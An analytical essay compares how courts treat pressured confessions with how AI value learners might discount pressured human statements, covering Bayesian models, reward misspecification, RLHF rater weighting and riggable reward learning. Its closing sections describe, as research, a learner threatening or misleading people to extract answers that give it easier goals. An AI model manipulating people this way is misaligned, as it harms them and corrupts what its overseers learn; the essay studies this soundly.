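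A sharp line can be worth this drawback if it lets police know in advance what they may not do. The American test gives police little such guidance, because they cannot easily predict how a judge will weigh all the circumstances. Leo and colleagues report that, apart from physical coercion, the U.S. Supreme Court has refused to name any method that always makes a confession involuntary.

An all-or-nothing choice also puts pressure on the judge. If the confession is the only strong evidence, excluding it may free someone the judge believes is a murderer, and the easiest way to avoid that is to find that the police did not go too far. The U.S. Supreme Court described this temptation in jurors, but judges can feel it too. A judge is supposed to ignore every sign that the confession is true, which the Court admitted may be difficult.

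Leo and colleagues report that in the false confession cases Garrett studied, judges often cited a confession's apparent reliability when ruling it voluntary. The confessions seemed reliable because of details that the police had usually leaked. Nearly all of these defendants had asked a judge to exclude the confession, and every judge refused. That result overstates how often judges fail to exclude false confessions, because an innocent person whose confession is excluded is less likely to be convicted and so to appear in a study of wrongful convictions.

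Successful challenges seem to be rare, however. Leo and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Peter Nardulli, in which the prosecution lost only 5 of 7,035 cases because a judge had excluded a confession. Judges may have excluded more confessions than that, since prosecutors can win without one. Leo and colleagues also quote the law professor Steven Duke, who described rulings that exclude confessions as extremely rare. This may be partly because police avoid methods that judges would reject. But it also fits an experiment in which three in ten judges saw no coercion in a fifteen-hour interrogation with a brandished gun and threats of execution.

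### When an appeals court finds a mistake

Until 1991, a conviction could not stand if the trial judge had wrongly admitted a coerced confession, however strong the other evidence was. In *Fulminante*, a different majority of five justices abandoned that rule. A conviction now survives if the prosecution proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. Rehnquist, writing for this majority, argued that an appeals court can compare a confession with the rest of the evidence but cannot measure the effect of, say, a biased judge.

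An appeals court making this comparison cannot simply remove the coerced confession's likelihood ratio and leave the others unchanged, because the confession may have affected how jurors judged the other evidence. Fulminante had also confessed to Sarivola's future wife, and the prosecution argued that her testimony made the first confession unnecessary. But jurors might have doubted her story if they had not heard a similar one from Sarivola. For reasons like this, five justices found that the error was not harmless, and Fulminante got a new trial.

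The harmless-error rule fits the reliability ground well, since a confession that made no difference to the verdict cannot have made it less accurate. The rule fits the other grounds badly, because police with a strong case have less to lose by coercing a confession if the conviction will probably stand, and because a court may wrong a defendant by using his coerced confession against him, even if it was not needed to convict him.

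### Requiring corroboration

A court can admit a confession but refuse to convict on it without other evidence. The oldest American version of this approach, the *corpus delicti* rule, requires independent evidence that the crime occurred. North Carolina adopted it in 1797, and by 1984 every state had some form of it. The rule protects people who confess to murdering someone who later turns up alive, but not the far more common false confessors, who admit to real crimes that somebody else committed.

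In 1954, the U.S. Supreme Court introduced a different rule for federal courts, requiring substantial independent evidence that the confession itself is trustworthy. Leo and colleagues think this rule is better in theory but say most courts using it demand very little evidence. Details the police have leaked can also pass for corroboration.

A corroboration rule doesn't change the confession's likelihood ratio, but requires the other evidence to reach a minimum strength. Ideally that minimum would rise with the pressure, because a single low minimum for all confessions gives the least protection to the suspects under the most pressure. Judging by the confession rates of the students accused of cheating, for instance, a confession obtained with both tactics would need much stronger other evidence than one obtained with neither.

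### Reliability hearings and recordings

In 1987, a Pennsylvania jury convicted Bruce Godschalk of two rapes. Detectives testified that he had volunteered details the public did not know, such as what one victim had been reading. The prosecutor told the jury that Godschalk could not possibly have guessed so many details. In 2002, after he had spent fifteen years in prison, DNA tests proved that another man had committed both rapes. Godschalk said he had worked out the details from the detectives' leading questions. The detectives had recorded his final confession but not the interrogation before it.

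The voluntariness test is poorly suited to such cases because revealing a detail to a suspect does not overbear his will. Leo and colleagues therefore propose that judges also hold a pretrial hearing on reliability. The defence would first have to produce some evidence that the confession was unreliable. The prosecution would then have to show that it was more likely than not reliable. The judge would consider, for example, whether the confession led police to new evidence, whether it included accurate details that the suspect could not easily have guessed or learned elsewhere, and whether it fitted the known facts.

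Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, American judges may already exclude evidence if the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. This test resembles the earlier comparison between a confession's true likelihood ratio and the larger one that jurors might use. But the rule strongly favours admission. Leo and colleagues would reverse that preference for confessions, requiring the prosecution to show that a confession's value outweighs the danger.

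They expect judges to exclude a confession only rarely, mainly when there is little other evidence and the confession contains errors or leaked details. Such a hearing would still end in an all-or-nothing ruling. It could also lead judges to confuse whether the confession is reliable with whether the suspect is guilty. For example, a confession obtained with both of the tactics used on the students has a likelihood ratio of 2.02. If the other evidence makes guilt 60 percent likely, the confession raises this to 75 percent and looks reliable, but if the other evidence makes guilt only 20 percent likely, it raises this to 34 percent and looks unreliable.

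Leo and colleagues would also prefer judges to consider reliability and voluntariness at the same hearing, to save time. A judge would then hear evidence that the confession was true while deciding whether the police had coerced it, a mixture the Supreme Court objected to in *Jackson*.

The proposal depends on complete recordings, because otherwise the judge cannot tell who first mentioned a detail. A recording also improves the evidence whichever side it favours. In the earlier example, it would show whether the police had promised forgiveness, and therefore whether the right ratio was 30 or 4. It would also have helped settle whether anyone struck Lego. A partial recording can be worse than none. Godschalk's jury heard a fluent confession without the questions that had shaped it.

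Leo and colleagues want courts to exclude any disputed confession from an interrogation that police did not record in full, except in emergencies. This would give police a strong reason to record, but courts would lose some true confessions. In 2010, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, proposed a milder law under which judges would consider a failure to record when deciding whether to exclude a confession, and would warn the jury about the failure. As of August 2026, section 76 of the English Act does not require a recording for a confession to be admitted.

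### Using part of what a confession provides

Section 76 keeps the *Warickshall* rule that an English court may hear about facts the police discovered through an excluded confession. However, the prosecution may not reveal that the accused led the police to them unless the defence does so first. How much the jury can still infer depends on where the police found the evidence. If Chattoor had hidden the diamonds in his own room, the jury could infer a good deal from the discovery. If he had buried them in a public garden, the discovery would show only that somebody had buried them, because the jury would not hear the strong evidence against him, which was that he knew where they were.

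This compromise works if the concern is reliability, because the diamonds are real whatever made him talk. But it leaves police with a reason to apply pressure, and the European Court's ruling in *Gäfgen* shows how hard it is to reconcile with a concern for dignity. American courts also ask whether later evidence was independent of the coercion. The Arizona court accepted Fulminante's second confession because he made it six months after the first, in casual conversation with someone who did not work for the government, when he presumably no longer needed protection.

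A court can also admit a statement for one purpose only. Section 76 allows the prosecution to use as much of an excluded confession as it needs to show that the accused speaks or writes in a particular way. For instance, if a ransom note and the written confession contained the same unusual misspelling, the prosecution could show the jury that part of the confession. Pressure might make an innocent man confess to kidnapping, but he would be unlikely to make the kidnapper's spelling mistake unless the police had shown him the note. However, jurors who see the misspelling may also realise that he confessed.

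### Banning lies to young suspects

Some American legislatures have replaced part of the vague voluntariness test with a list of forbidden tactics. In 2021, Illinois became the first state to ban police from lying to children during interrogations, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Illinois Bans Police Deception in Juvenile Interrogations* (2021). The ban covers lies about the evidence and unauthorised statements about leniency. By November 2024, ten states had effectively banned such deception, and some campaigners wanted to protect adults too, according to KBIA's *It's legal for police to use deception in interrogations* (2024).

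These laws do not always exclude the resulting statement. The Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in Nevada* explains that Nevada courts presume the statement was involuntary, but the prosecution can overcome that presumption by a preponderance of the evidence. The child therefore does not have to prove that the lie overbore his will. But if the prosecution contests the presumption, the judge may have to weigh all the circumstances again, with the same temptation to admit a confession that seems true.

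California's ban is broader. It also forbids threats and manipulative tactics such as minimization, which means offering sympathy and excuses, according to the Innocence Project's *Deception in Juvenile Interrogations in California*. Among the accused students, minimization on its own made the whole exchange more informative, so banning it could deprive courts of some information. But those students were adults or nearly so. Steven Drizin, a law professor quoted in CSG Midwest's *Should deception be allowed in police interrogation of juveniles* (2024), points out that children defer to authority more than adults do, especially in an interrogation room. If minimization makes innocent children confess much more often than innocent students do, the loss of information would be smaller, and the ban might even leave courts better informed.

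### Abolishing confession evidence

In *The Case for the Abolition of Criminal Confessions*, Krishnamurthi argues that courts should exclude every confession instead of distinguishing between degrees of pressure. He argues that a suspect has a good reason to confess, whether or not he is guilty, if he faces a long sentence and is told that the evidence is strong and that confessing will bring a lighter punishment. A confession therefore does little to separate the guilty from the innocent, but jurors treat it as nearly conclusive. If courts stopped using confessions, police would have less reason to press for them, and innocent suspects would no longer have to choose between confessing and risking a harsher sentence.

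The first step is not enough to support Krishnamurthi's conclusion. Guilty and innocent people can both have a reason to confess but do so at very different rates, as the students who were offered a deal did. By the earlier rule, excluding the confession of a student who faced neither tactic is a smaller error than admitting it only if jurors would treat guilty people as more than about 59 times (7.67 squared) as likely to confess as innocent people. A juror who thinks that 60 percent of guilty people and fewer than 1 percent of innocent people would confess is above that threshold. Abolition may therefore protect defendants from very credulous jurors, but it discards good evidence when jurors are less credulous.

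Abolishing confessions as evidence would also leave courts with some lines to draw. Krishnamurthi defines a confession as an admission that the speaker knows the government will use to prosecute him. Fulminante thought he was talking to a friend, so the ban would not have covered his confession, and a court would still have had to decide whether Sarivola had coerced it. The definition also leaves out corroborating information that a suspect provides. Police could no longer use the words "I did it", but they would still have a reason to press for details. Such details made Godschalk's false confession so convincing.

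## A value learner that models the pressure and discounts

A court has to either admit a confession or exclude it, but a value learner can weight each statement according to its model of people. It has to estimate how pressure changed what people said, but it doesn't have to separate acceptable pressure from unacceptable pressure. This section covers pressure from someone other than the learner, such as an employer who reads the answers to a staff survey, a relative in the room, or a pollster who words a question to get a particular answer.

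### Values as the hidden cause

The Bayesian proposal reuses the network for confessions, but the hidden cause of what a person says is their values instead of their guilt. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each candidate reward function, taking the pressure into account.

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, a post dated 15 September 2016, Stuart Armstrong doubted that existing designs could do this well. Armstrong complained that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and its cooperative version both leave the model of the human underspecified.

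In the comments, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the Bayesian approach. He argued that anyone who specifies how statements depend on preferences will naturally treat the preferences as a cause of the statements. Pressure can then change what a person says without changing what the learner is trying to find out. Christiano thought that a learner that accepts whatever people say has abandoned this approach.

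Armstrong replied that a learner can follow Bayes' rule and still have a bad model of people. In his example, someone threatens a person with a gun and tells them to report being maximally happy. A learner with a sensible model concludes that the person is lying, but one that assumes people are perfectly rational concludes that the person really likes being threatened in this way.

Almost anyone held at gunpoint would say they were happy if told to, whether or not it was true, so the statement is not evidence of how the person feels. That does not make it false. It is sensible to believe the person is lying, but this belief comes from the prior that few people are happy with a gun pointed at them.

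Christiano agreed that a good model would be very hard to specify, and doubted that anyone could do it. Placing values upstream determines where pressure belongs in the model, but not how strong the pressure is.

### Adding pressure to a model of choice

Most research on reward learning assumes that people choose noisily, picking an option more often the better it is. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use the standard formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two options, then:

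P(chooses A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow reward. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the better option. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. Only the difference in reward matters, so with v = R(A) − R(B) the formula becomes:

P(chooses A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−βv)]

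A threat or promise gives the person another reason to say A, whatever they want. Let m be the strength of that reason, measured in the same units as v:

P(says A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(v + m))]

Exhaustion and confusion work differently. They lower β, which makes answers more random without pushing them in a particular direction.

Suppose that the elderly woman whose son wants her house either wants to move into the nursing home (v = 2) or wants to stay (v = −2), that the two are equally likely, and that β is 1. The table shows what a learner should believe after she answers in front of her son.

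| Pressure (m) | Agrees if she wants to move | Agrees if she wants to stay | Likelihood ratio of agreeing | Wants to move, if she agrees | Wants to move, if she objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 66% | 3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% | 2% |

Pressure makes her agreement weaker evidence and her objections stronger evidence, as with the students' confessions and denials. A learner that excluded everything she said in front of her son would lose those objections.

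The learner also cannot exclude her agreement and keep her objections. With a pressure of 2, she agrees 74 percent of the time on average. If the learner stays at 50 percent whenever she agrees and drops to 3 percent whenever she objects, its average belief that she wants to move falls to 38 percent. This violates conservation of expected evidence, and over many conversations the learner would conclude too often that people want to stay at home.

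### How much pressure it took

In this model, the woman has a 50% chance of giving in when the pressure exactly balances her wish to stay (m = −v). The amount of pressure needed to make her agree is therefore evidence of how strongly she wants to stay.

Suppose she is equally likely to want to move (v = 2), mildly prefer to stay (v = −2) or strongly prefer to stay (v = −6). Her son asks four times, with pressures of 0, 2, 4 and 6. She refuses three times and then says she is happy to move. The calculation treats the four answers as independent once her wishes are fixed.

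| What she wants | Belief after hearing only the last answer | Belief after hearing all four |
|---|---|---|
| To move | 40% | Less than 0.01% |
| To stay, mildly | 40% | 11% |
| To stay, strongly | 20% | 89% |

A learner given only her last answer estimates that she is twice as likely to want to move as to be strongly opposed. If it is given the whole conversation, it infers that she almost certainly wants to stay, even though she ended by saying the opposite. Bruce Godschalk's jury had a similar problem because it heard only his final confession.

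Knowing only how hard the son pushed can still help the learner. He probably would not have threatened to stop visiting if he had expected her to agree without the threat. But he may have used far more pressure than he needed, and then the learner would learn more about him than about her from how hard he pushed.

### When unreliable answers are more useful

Barnett and colleagues asked which of several human teachers a learner should question, and found that a less rational teacher is often more informative. Suppose option A is slightly better than option B. A perfectly rational teacher always chooses A, so the learner finds out that A is better but not by how much. A teacher who sometimes confuses options of similar value occasionally chooses B, and the frequency of these mistakes shows that the gap is small.

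Which teacher is better to ask depends on what the learner already knows. If the learner has no idea which option is better, it learns more from the more rational teacher. Less rational teachers become more useful once the learner is fairly sure which option is better and needs to know by how much.

Barnett and colleagues tested this in a simulation about recommending restaurants, with 21 teachers whose rationality, β, ranged from 0 to 4. The learner asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. Choosing the most informative teacher for each question gave more accurate results than always asking the most rational teacher or choosing at random. The learner began with highly rational teachers and moved to less rational ones as it became more confident.

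Pressure of a known strength can have the same effect. Without pressure, a single answer gives 0.47 bits of information about whether the woman wants to move or mildly prefers to stay, but under a pressure of 4 it gives only 0.05 bits. An answer about moving also shows whether her wish to stay is mild or strong, but here it gives 0.05 bits without pressure and 0.47 bits under a pressure of 4. Without pressure, she would probably refuse in either case. Under a pressure of 4, she gives in 88 percent of the time if her wish is mild and 12 percent if it is strong.

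The advantage depends on knowing β or m, and Barnett and colleagues gave the learner each teacher's β. Two papers from 2026 instead estimate reliability from people's answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give more weight to the judgments of reliable raters when training a language model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes down-weighting raters whose answers are inconsistent. Favouring reliable raters does not contradict the earlier finding, because Huang and colleagues mainly want to know which of two answers is better, and reliable raters are the best guides to that.

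### Different values behind the same words

The pressure term creates a difficulty of its own, because the formula contains only the sum v + m. The woman would agree 88 percent of the time in each of these situations:

| What she wants | v | Pressure (m) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To move | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| To stay, mildly | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| To stay, strongly | −6 | 8 | 2 |

The learner could not tell these apart from any number of conversations in front of her son unless it had some other way to measure the pressure. Talking to her alone would help if she felt no pressure then. But she may expect her son to hear about it, and the learner cannot tell from her answers alone whether she does.

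Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a much more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the person's wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

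More observation does not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. They show that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy in statistics, fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script, or wants whatever they happen to do. Even a reasonable explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the reverse of everything but plans against those wants, and so behaves in the same way.

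In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people whom a machine has manipulated or coerced. One explanation of the coerced behaviour is that the person is rational and wants different things when coerced, which is what the naive learner infers about the man at gunpoint. Another is that the person still wants the same things but the coercion has overridden those wants. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the learner needs a prior that makes the first very improbable.

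To choose between explanations, a learner needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation. One candidate is that the son's presence never makes his mother less likely to say what he wants to hear, which means m is never negative. If so, frequent objections in front of him are good evidence that she wants to stay, however strong the pressure is.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this kind, which designers could try to build in. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that such judgments vary between cultures and even within one person. The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions, though a few modest ones may be enough in ordinary cases.

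### When the model of people is slightly wrong

A learner's model is misspecified when it doesn't match how people actually produce statements. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) says it is well known that the standard models are wrong in most applications. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that a realistic model would have to vary with the person, the setting and time. The same is true of a model of pressure, since a manager's frown may silence a new employee but not one who is about to retire.

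In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a learner can sometimes infer more from an irrational person than from a rational one if it knows the type of irrationality. But wrongly assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than differences between types of irrationality did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality takes this as evidence that the far one is not much better.

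*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small mistake in the learner's model of a person can, in theory, do great damage. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, it is possible to construct a bias so small that the model is almost exactly right but the inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour only at the actions the learner happened to observe.

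The second result is more reassuring. If the probability of each action responds smoothly enough to the person's values, then:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of behaviour

The error in the model of behaviour is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the values change. As long as c is not close to zero, a more accurate model of behaviour guarantees a smaller maximum error about what people want.

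Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The inferred goal became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved the learner's model of the players from perfect play towards the way people really played.

Heavy pressure weakens this guarantee because it pushes c towards zero. In the choice model with β equal to 1 and values between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105 without pressure and 0.0025 under a pressure of 4. At that pressure, the same error in the model of behaviour allows an error in the inferred values about 43 times as large as it would without pressure.

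Strong pressure makes people with different preferences answer almost alike. Without pressure, someone with a preference of 1 agrees 73 percent of the time and someone with a preference of 2 agrees 88 percent of the time. Under a pressure of 4, they agree 99.3 and 99.8 percent of the time. A learner whose predicted rate of agreement is off by half a percentage point could then mistake one preference for the other.

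In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit, and find that "very mild misspecification" can lead to very large errors. Both papers give reason for caution about pressured statements, since Hong and colleagues' guarantee is weakest where the pressure is greatest.

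Discounting can therefore be worse than exclusion even for a learner that knows about the pressure. Suppose the son's pressure is 4 but the learner thinks it is 2. When the woman agrees, the learner uses a ratio of 2.0 instead of the true 1.1. By the earlier rule, exclusion would be the smaller error here, because 2.0 is greater than the square of the true ratio, about 1.3. Overestimating the pressure is safer, because the learner then uses a ratio between 1 and the true one.

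### No DNA test for values

Researchers learned how juries misjudge confessions partly because DNA sometimes proved that the confessor was innocent. No similar test can show what a person wants. Experiments can get around this by assigning people a goal, as the spacecraft game did. The cheating experiment similarly created guilty and innocent students, so the researchers knew which confessions were true. But results from a game with an assigned goal may not carry over to what people want for their own lives.

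For some questions there may be no fact to discover. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong discusses a 1950 survey that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States and whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. Their answers depended heavily on which question came first.

| Journalists | Agreed when the communist question came first | Agreed when the American question came first |
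|---|---|---|
| Communist, in the United States | 36% | 73% |
| American, in the Soviet Union | 66% | 90% |

The choice model fits these figures surprisingly well. With β equal to 1, changing the order makes a difference of 1.57 units for the first question and 1.53 for the second, so a single pressure term of about 1.55 accounts for both. But because the figures give only the difference between the two orders, we cannot tell from them whether asking about communists first suppressed people's real tolerance or asking about Americans first shamed them into expressing tolerance they did not feel.

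Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what such people's true values are. Most of them probably had some sympathy for both press freedom and national security, and the first question brought one of these to mind. If so, their values depend partly on the conversation, and a learner that subtracts the pressure has no fixed values left to find. Someone has to decide which way of asking should count, which is itself a value judgment.

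The woman's case seems different because she may have a settled wish to stay that she hides from her son, and the learner can be right or wrong about that wish. The Bayesian proposal suits statements like hers better than answers to a question someone has never thought about.

### Filtering and weighting human feedback

Developers already train language models on millions of human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these judgments vary with instructions, fatigue and interface design, and that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer. Researchers have therefore compared ways of discarding or discounting doubtful judgments.

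Huang and colleagues used 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. Their method alternates between estimating which answer was better and estimating how often each rater gets it right. It then trains the model with more weight on comparisons where reliable raters agree. They compared this with standard training and with a filter that removed the comparisons in which raters were least confident. They scored each approach by its win rate against older versions of GPT-4 on two tests.

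| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all comparisons weighted equally | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Standard, after filtering by confidence | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| Full method | 46.6% | 38.3% |
| Full method without the weights | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Weights without the re-estimated preferences | 42.5% | 35.8% |

The full method beat filtering, but this doesn't clearly show that down-weighting works better than exclusion. The weights alone did little or nothing. Most of the gain came from re-estimating which answer the raters preferred, a step that also discards comparisons with no clear winner. It classed 29 percent of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12 percent under a simple vote, so the method excludes a lot of data before weighting the rest.

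*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) puts exclusion and down-weighting on one scale. Each comparison gets a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the recorded preference is the true one and not reversed. At a weight of 1, the learner fully trusts the comparison. At one half, the comparison is uninformative, which amounts to excluding it, and at 0 the learner treats it as evidence for the opposite preference. When true preferences are clear-cut, the likelihood ratio is w / (1 − w), so a weight below one half gives a ratio below 1, which corresponds to a confession that suggests innocence.

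In simulations, Luo and colleagues reversed 10 to 40 percent of the preferences, either at random or in a pattern tied to an irrelevant feature. The table shows the average error in the inferred preferences, as a fraction of their true size.

| Treatment of doubtful comparisons | Random reversals | Patterned reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust them all | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Discard | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Down-weight or reverse | 0.38 | 0.53 |
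| Correct every reversal (an ideal) | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Discarding produced most of the improvement, and weighting added a little more. Both worked much less well against patterned reversals, which are more like the effect of pressure because a threat pushes answers in one direction.

Luo and colleagues then trained a language model on 19,852 comparisons, some reversed at random, and measured how often its answers beat those of a model trained in the standard way with no reversals. With 30 percent reversed, the model's answers won 34.5 percent of the time under standard training, 55.1 percent under their method, and 54.0 percent under an earlier method called PLC-DPO.

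These win rates do not show that the methods succeed by finding the bad comparisons. PLC-DPO did almost equally well even though it spread its corrections across reversed and correct comparisons about as random selection would. At most half of the comparisons that Luo and colleagues' method flagged had been reversed. Both methods also beat standard training when nobody had reversed any comparisons, so some of the gain must come from something else.

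A more basic problem is that both Luo's and Huang's methods judge reliability by agreement. Luo and colleagues say their approach relies on most comparisons being reliable. Their formula fits equally well if every preference is reversed and every weight w becomes 1 − w. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between a person's wants and their opposites. Luo's method resolves this ambiguity by starting from the assumption that people generally mean what they say.

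That assumption is reasonable when raters make scattered mistakes, but it fails when the same pressure affects most of them. Suppose 80 percent of a company's staff praise a manager who can read their answers, and 20 percent complain. A learner that relies on agreement would treat the complaints as errors and discount or even reverse them, although in the choice model a complaint made under pressure is the strongest evidence available. The consistency checks in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* would not detect this, because a frightened employee can give the same answer every time. To discount correctly, the learner needs evidence about the pressure, such as whether the manager could see who said what.

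## When the learner can apply the pressure itself

A value learner that questions people can also threaten, flatter or mislead them. It is both the interrogator who obtains a statement and the fact-finder who decides what it proves. Like police who want a conviction and gain from a confession, a learner can gain from a particular answer, because some wishes are easier to satisfy than others and it scores higher if it concludes that people have the easy ones. Whether this gives it a reason to apply pressure depends on how it draws conclusions from answers.

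### Looking at a coin and setting it

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces a paper on this problem, illustrates it with a coin that someone has tossed but the machine hasn't seen. The machine should pursue one goal if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. Before looking, it gives each goal a 50 percent probability. Looking would make it certain of one goal or the other, with a 50 percent chance of each, so its average belief is the same whether or not it looks, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

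Now suppose the machine can also set the coin to heads. Whenever it does, its belief in the first goal rises from 50 to 100 percent. The machine still bases its belief on what it sees, and the coin does show heads, but the machine has chosen its goal instead of discovering it. Asking an elderly woman in private where she wants to live is like looking at the coin, while first telling her that her son will stop visiting unless she agrees to move is like setting it.

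A rule can look harmless and still allow this. In another example from the post, a machine must find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. Its rule is to work out which guard is truthful and then believe his answer. If it has almost identified the truthful guard and expects him to say "cake", but death would be easier to provide, the machine does better by never finishing its inquiry or by forcing the truthful guard to say "death".

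### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines these problems precisely. A machine alternates between actions and observations for a fixed number of steps, and the complete record is a history, h. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A learning process is any rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability, given the history. This definition even includes writing down a goal and then obeying it.

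Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. A learning process is unriggable if this sum is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far:

Σ P(h | policy) × e(h)

A learning process is riggable if the machine can shift its own expected conclusion. If there are only two candidate conclusions, the process is unriggable when no policy changes the average probability of either.

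An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend only on the environment, μ, which the machine can learn about but not choose:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments. The machine's actions and observations can change its conclusion only by showing which environment it is in. Christiano's proposal to treat values as a cause of statements has this form.

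Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", it is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the choice of parent doesn't change the odds, but it is still influenceable, because that choice can change the answer.

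Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a machine plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win. The two possible reward functions are a reward for white winning and a reward for black winning. Before the toss, the machine can swap them so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50 percent chance, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is far easier than winning.

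Armstrong and colleagues prove three main results:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Every unriggable process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function, and therefore the same best behaviour, if the set of environments is large enough. The post adds that this set may have to include impossible environments.
- A machine that does its best under an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every candidate reward function.
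- A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the machine to choose such a policy.

The third result means only that nothing in the learning process itself prevents a riggable learner from making this sacrifice. Whether the learner makes it depends on which rewards go with which answers.

### Paying to hear the easier answer

The example of the child illustrates the sacrifice. Suppose the banker reward function gives 10 for being a banker, and the doctor function gives 1 for being a doctor. The mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either function.

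| Action | Reward under the banker function | Reward under the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Reward the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother is worse by 1 whichever function is right. The child asks her anyway, because 9 is more than 1.

A threat also makes things worse under both hypotheses, because it distresses the elderly woman whether she wants to move or to stay. A riggable learner will still threaten her if forcing her to agree gives it a goal that is easy enough to achieve.

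### An uninfluenceable goal can still reward manipulation

A commenter on the post, apparently the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman, objected that the mathematical property does not guarantee what its name implies. Suppose a machine is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile as much as possible. Nothing it does can change that goal, so the learning process is as safe as the definitions require. But the machine has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

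The objection is correct, because uninfluenceability only constrains how a machine settles on a goal and doesn't protect the people it affects while pursuing that goal. If a reward function counts what the woman says about her happiness instead of how happy she is, the learner gains by making her say she is happy, even though it learned that reward function in an uninfluenceable way. The commenter suggested modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment.

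### What a learner gains from pressure under different policies

An invented example shows how the treatment of pressured statements affects what a learner does. The woman is equally likely to want to move into the nursing home or to stay at home. Moving her is worth 10 if she wants to move. Supporting her at home is worth 4 if she wants to stay, because home care is hard to arrange. The wrong choice is worth 0. She tells the truth if the learner asks gently, but if it presses her, she agrees to move whether or not she wants to.

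The learner can predict from her manner what she would say if asked gently. But in the first three rows of the table, its rule counts only spoken answers as evidence about her wishes.

| Treatment of pressured answers | When the learner presses her | Average belief that she wants to move | Score by its own belief | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes them at face value | When it expects her to refuse | 100% | 10 | 5 |
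| Discounts them too little | When it expects her to refuse | 92% | 9.2 | 5 |
| Discards them | When it expects her to refuse | 75% | 7.5 | 5 |
| Discounts them correctly | Never | 50% | 7 | 7 |

In the bottom row, the learner has a correct model and her wishes were fixed before the conversation. The learner gives a forced agreement no weight, and no way of questioning her can raise its average belief that she wants the easier option.

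Such a learner has no reason to extract a particular answer, but it might still press her to find out how strongly she wants to stay. It would refrain only if it gave enough weight to her distress or if its designers forbade pressure.

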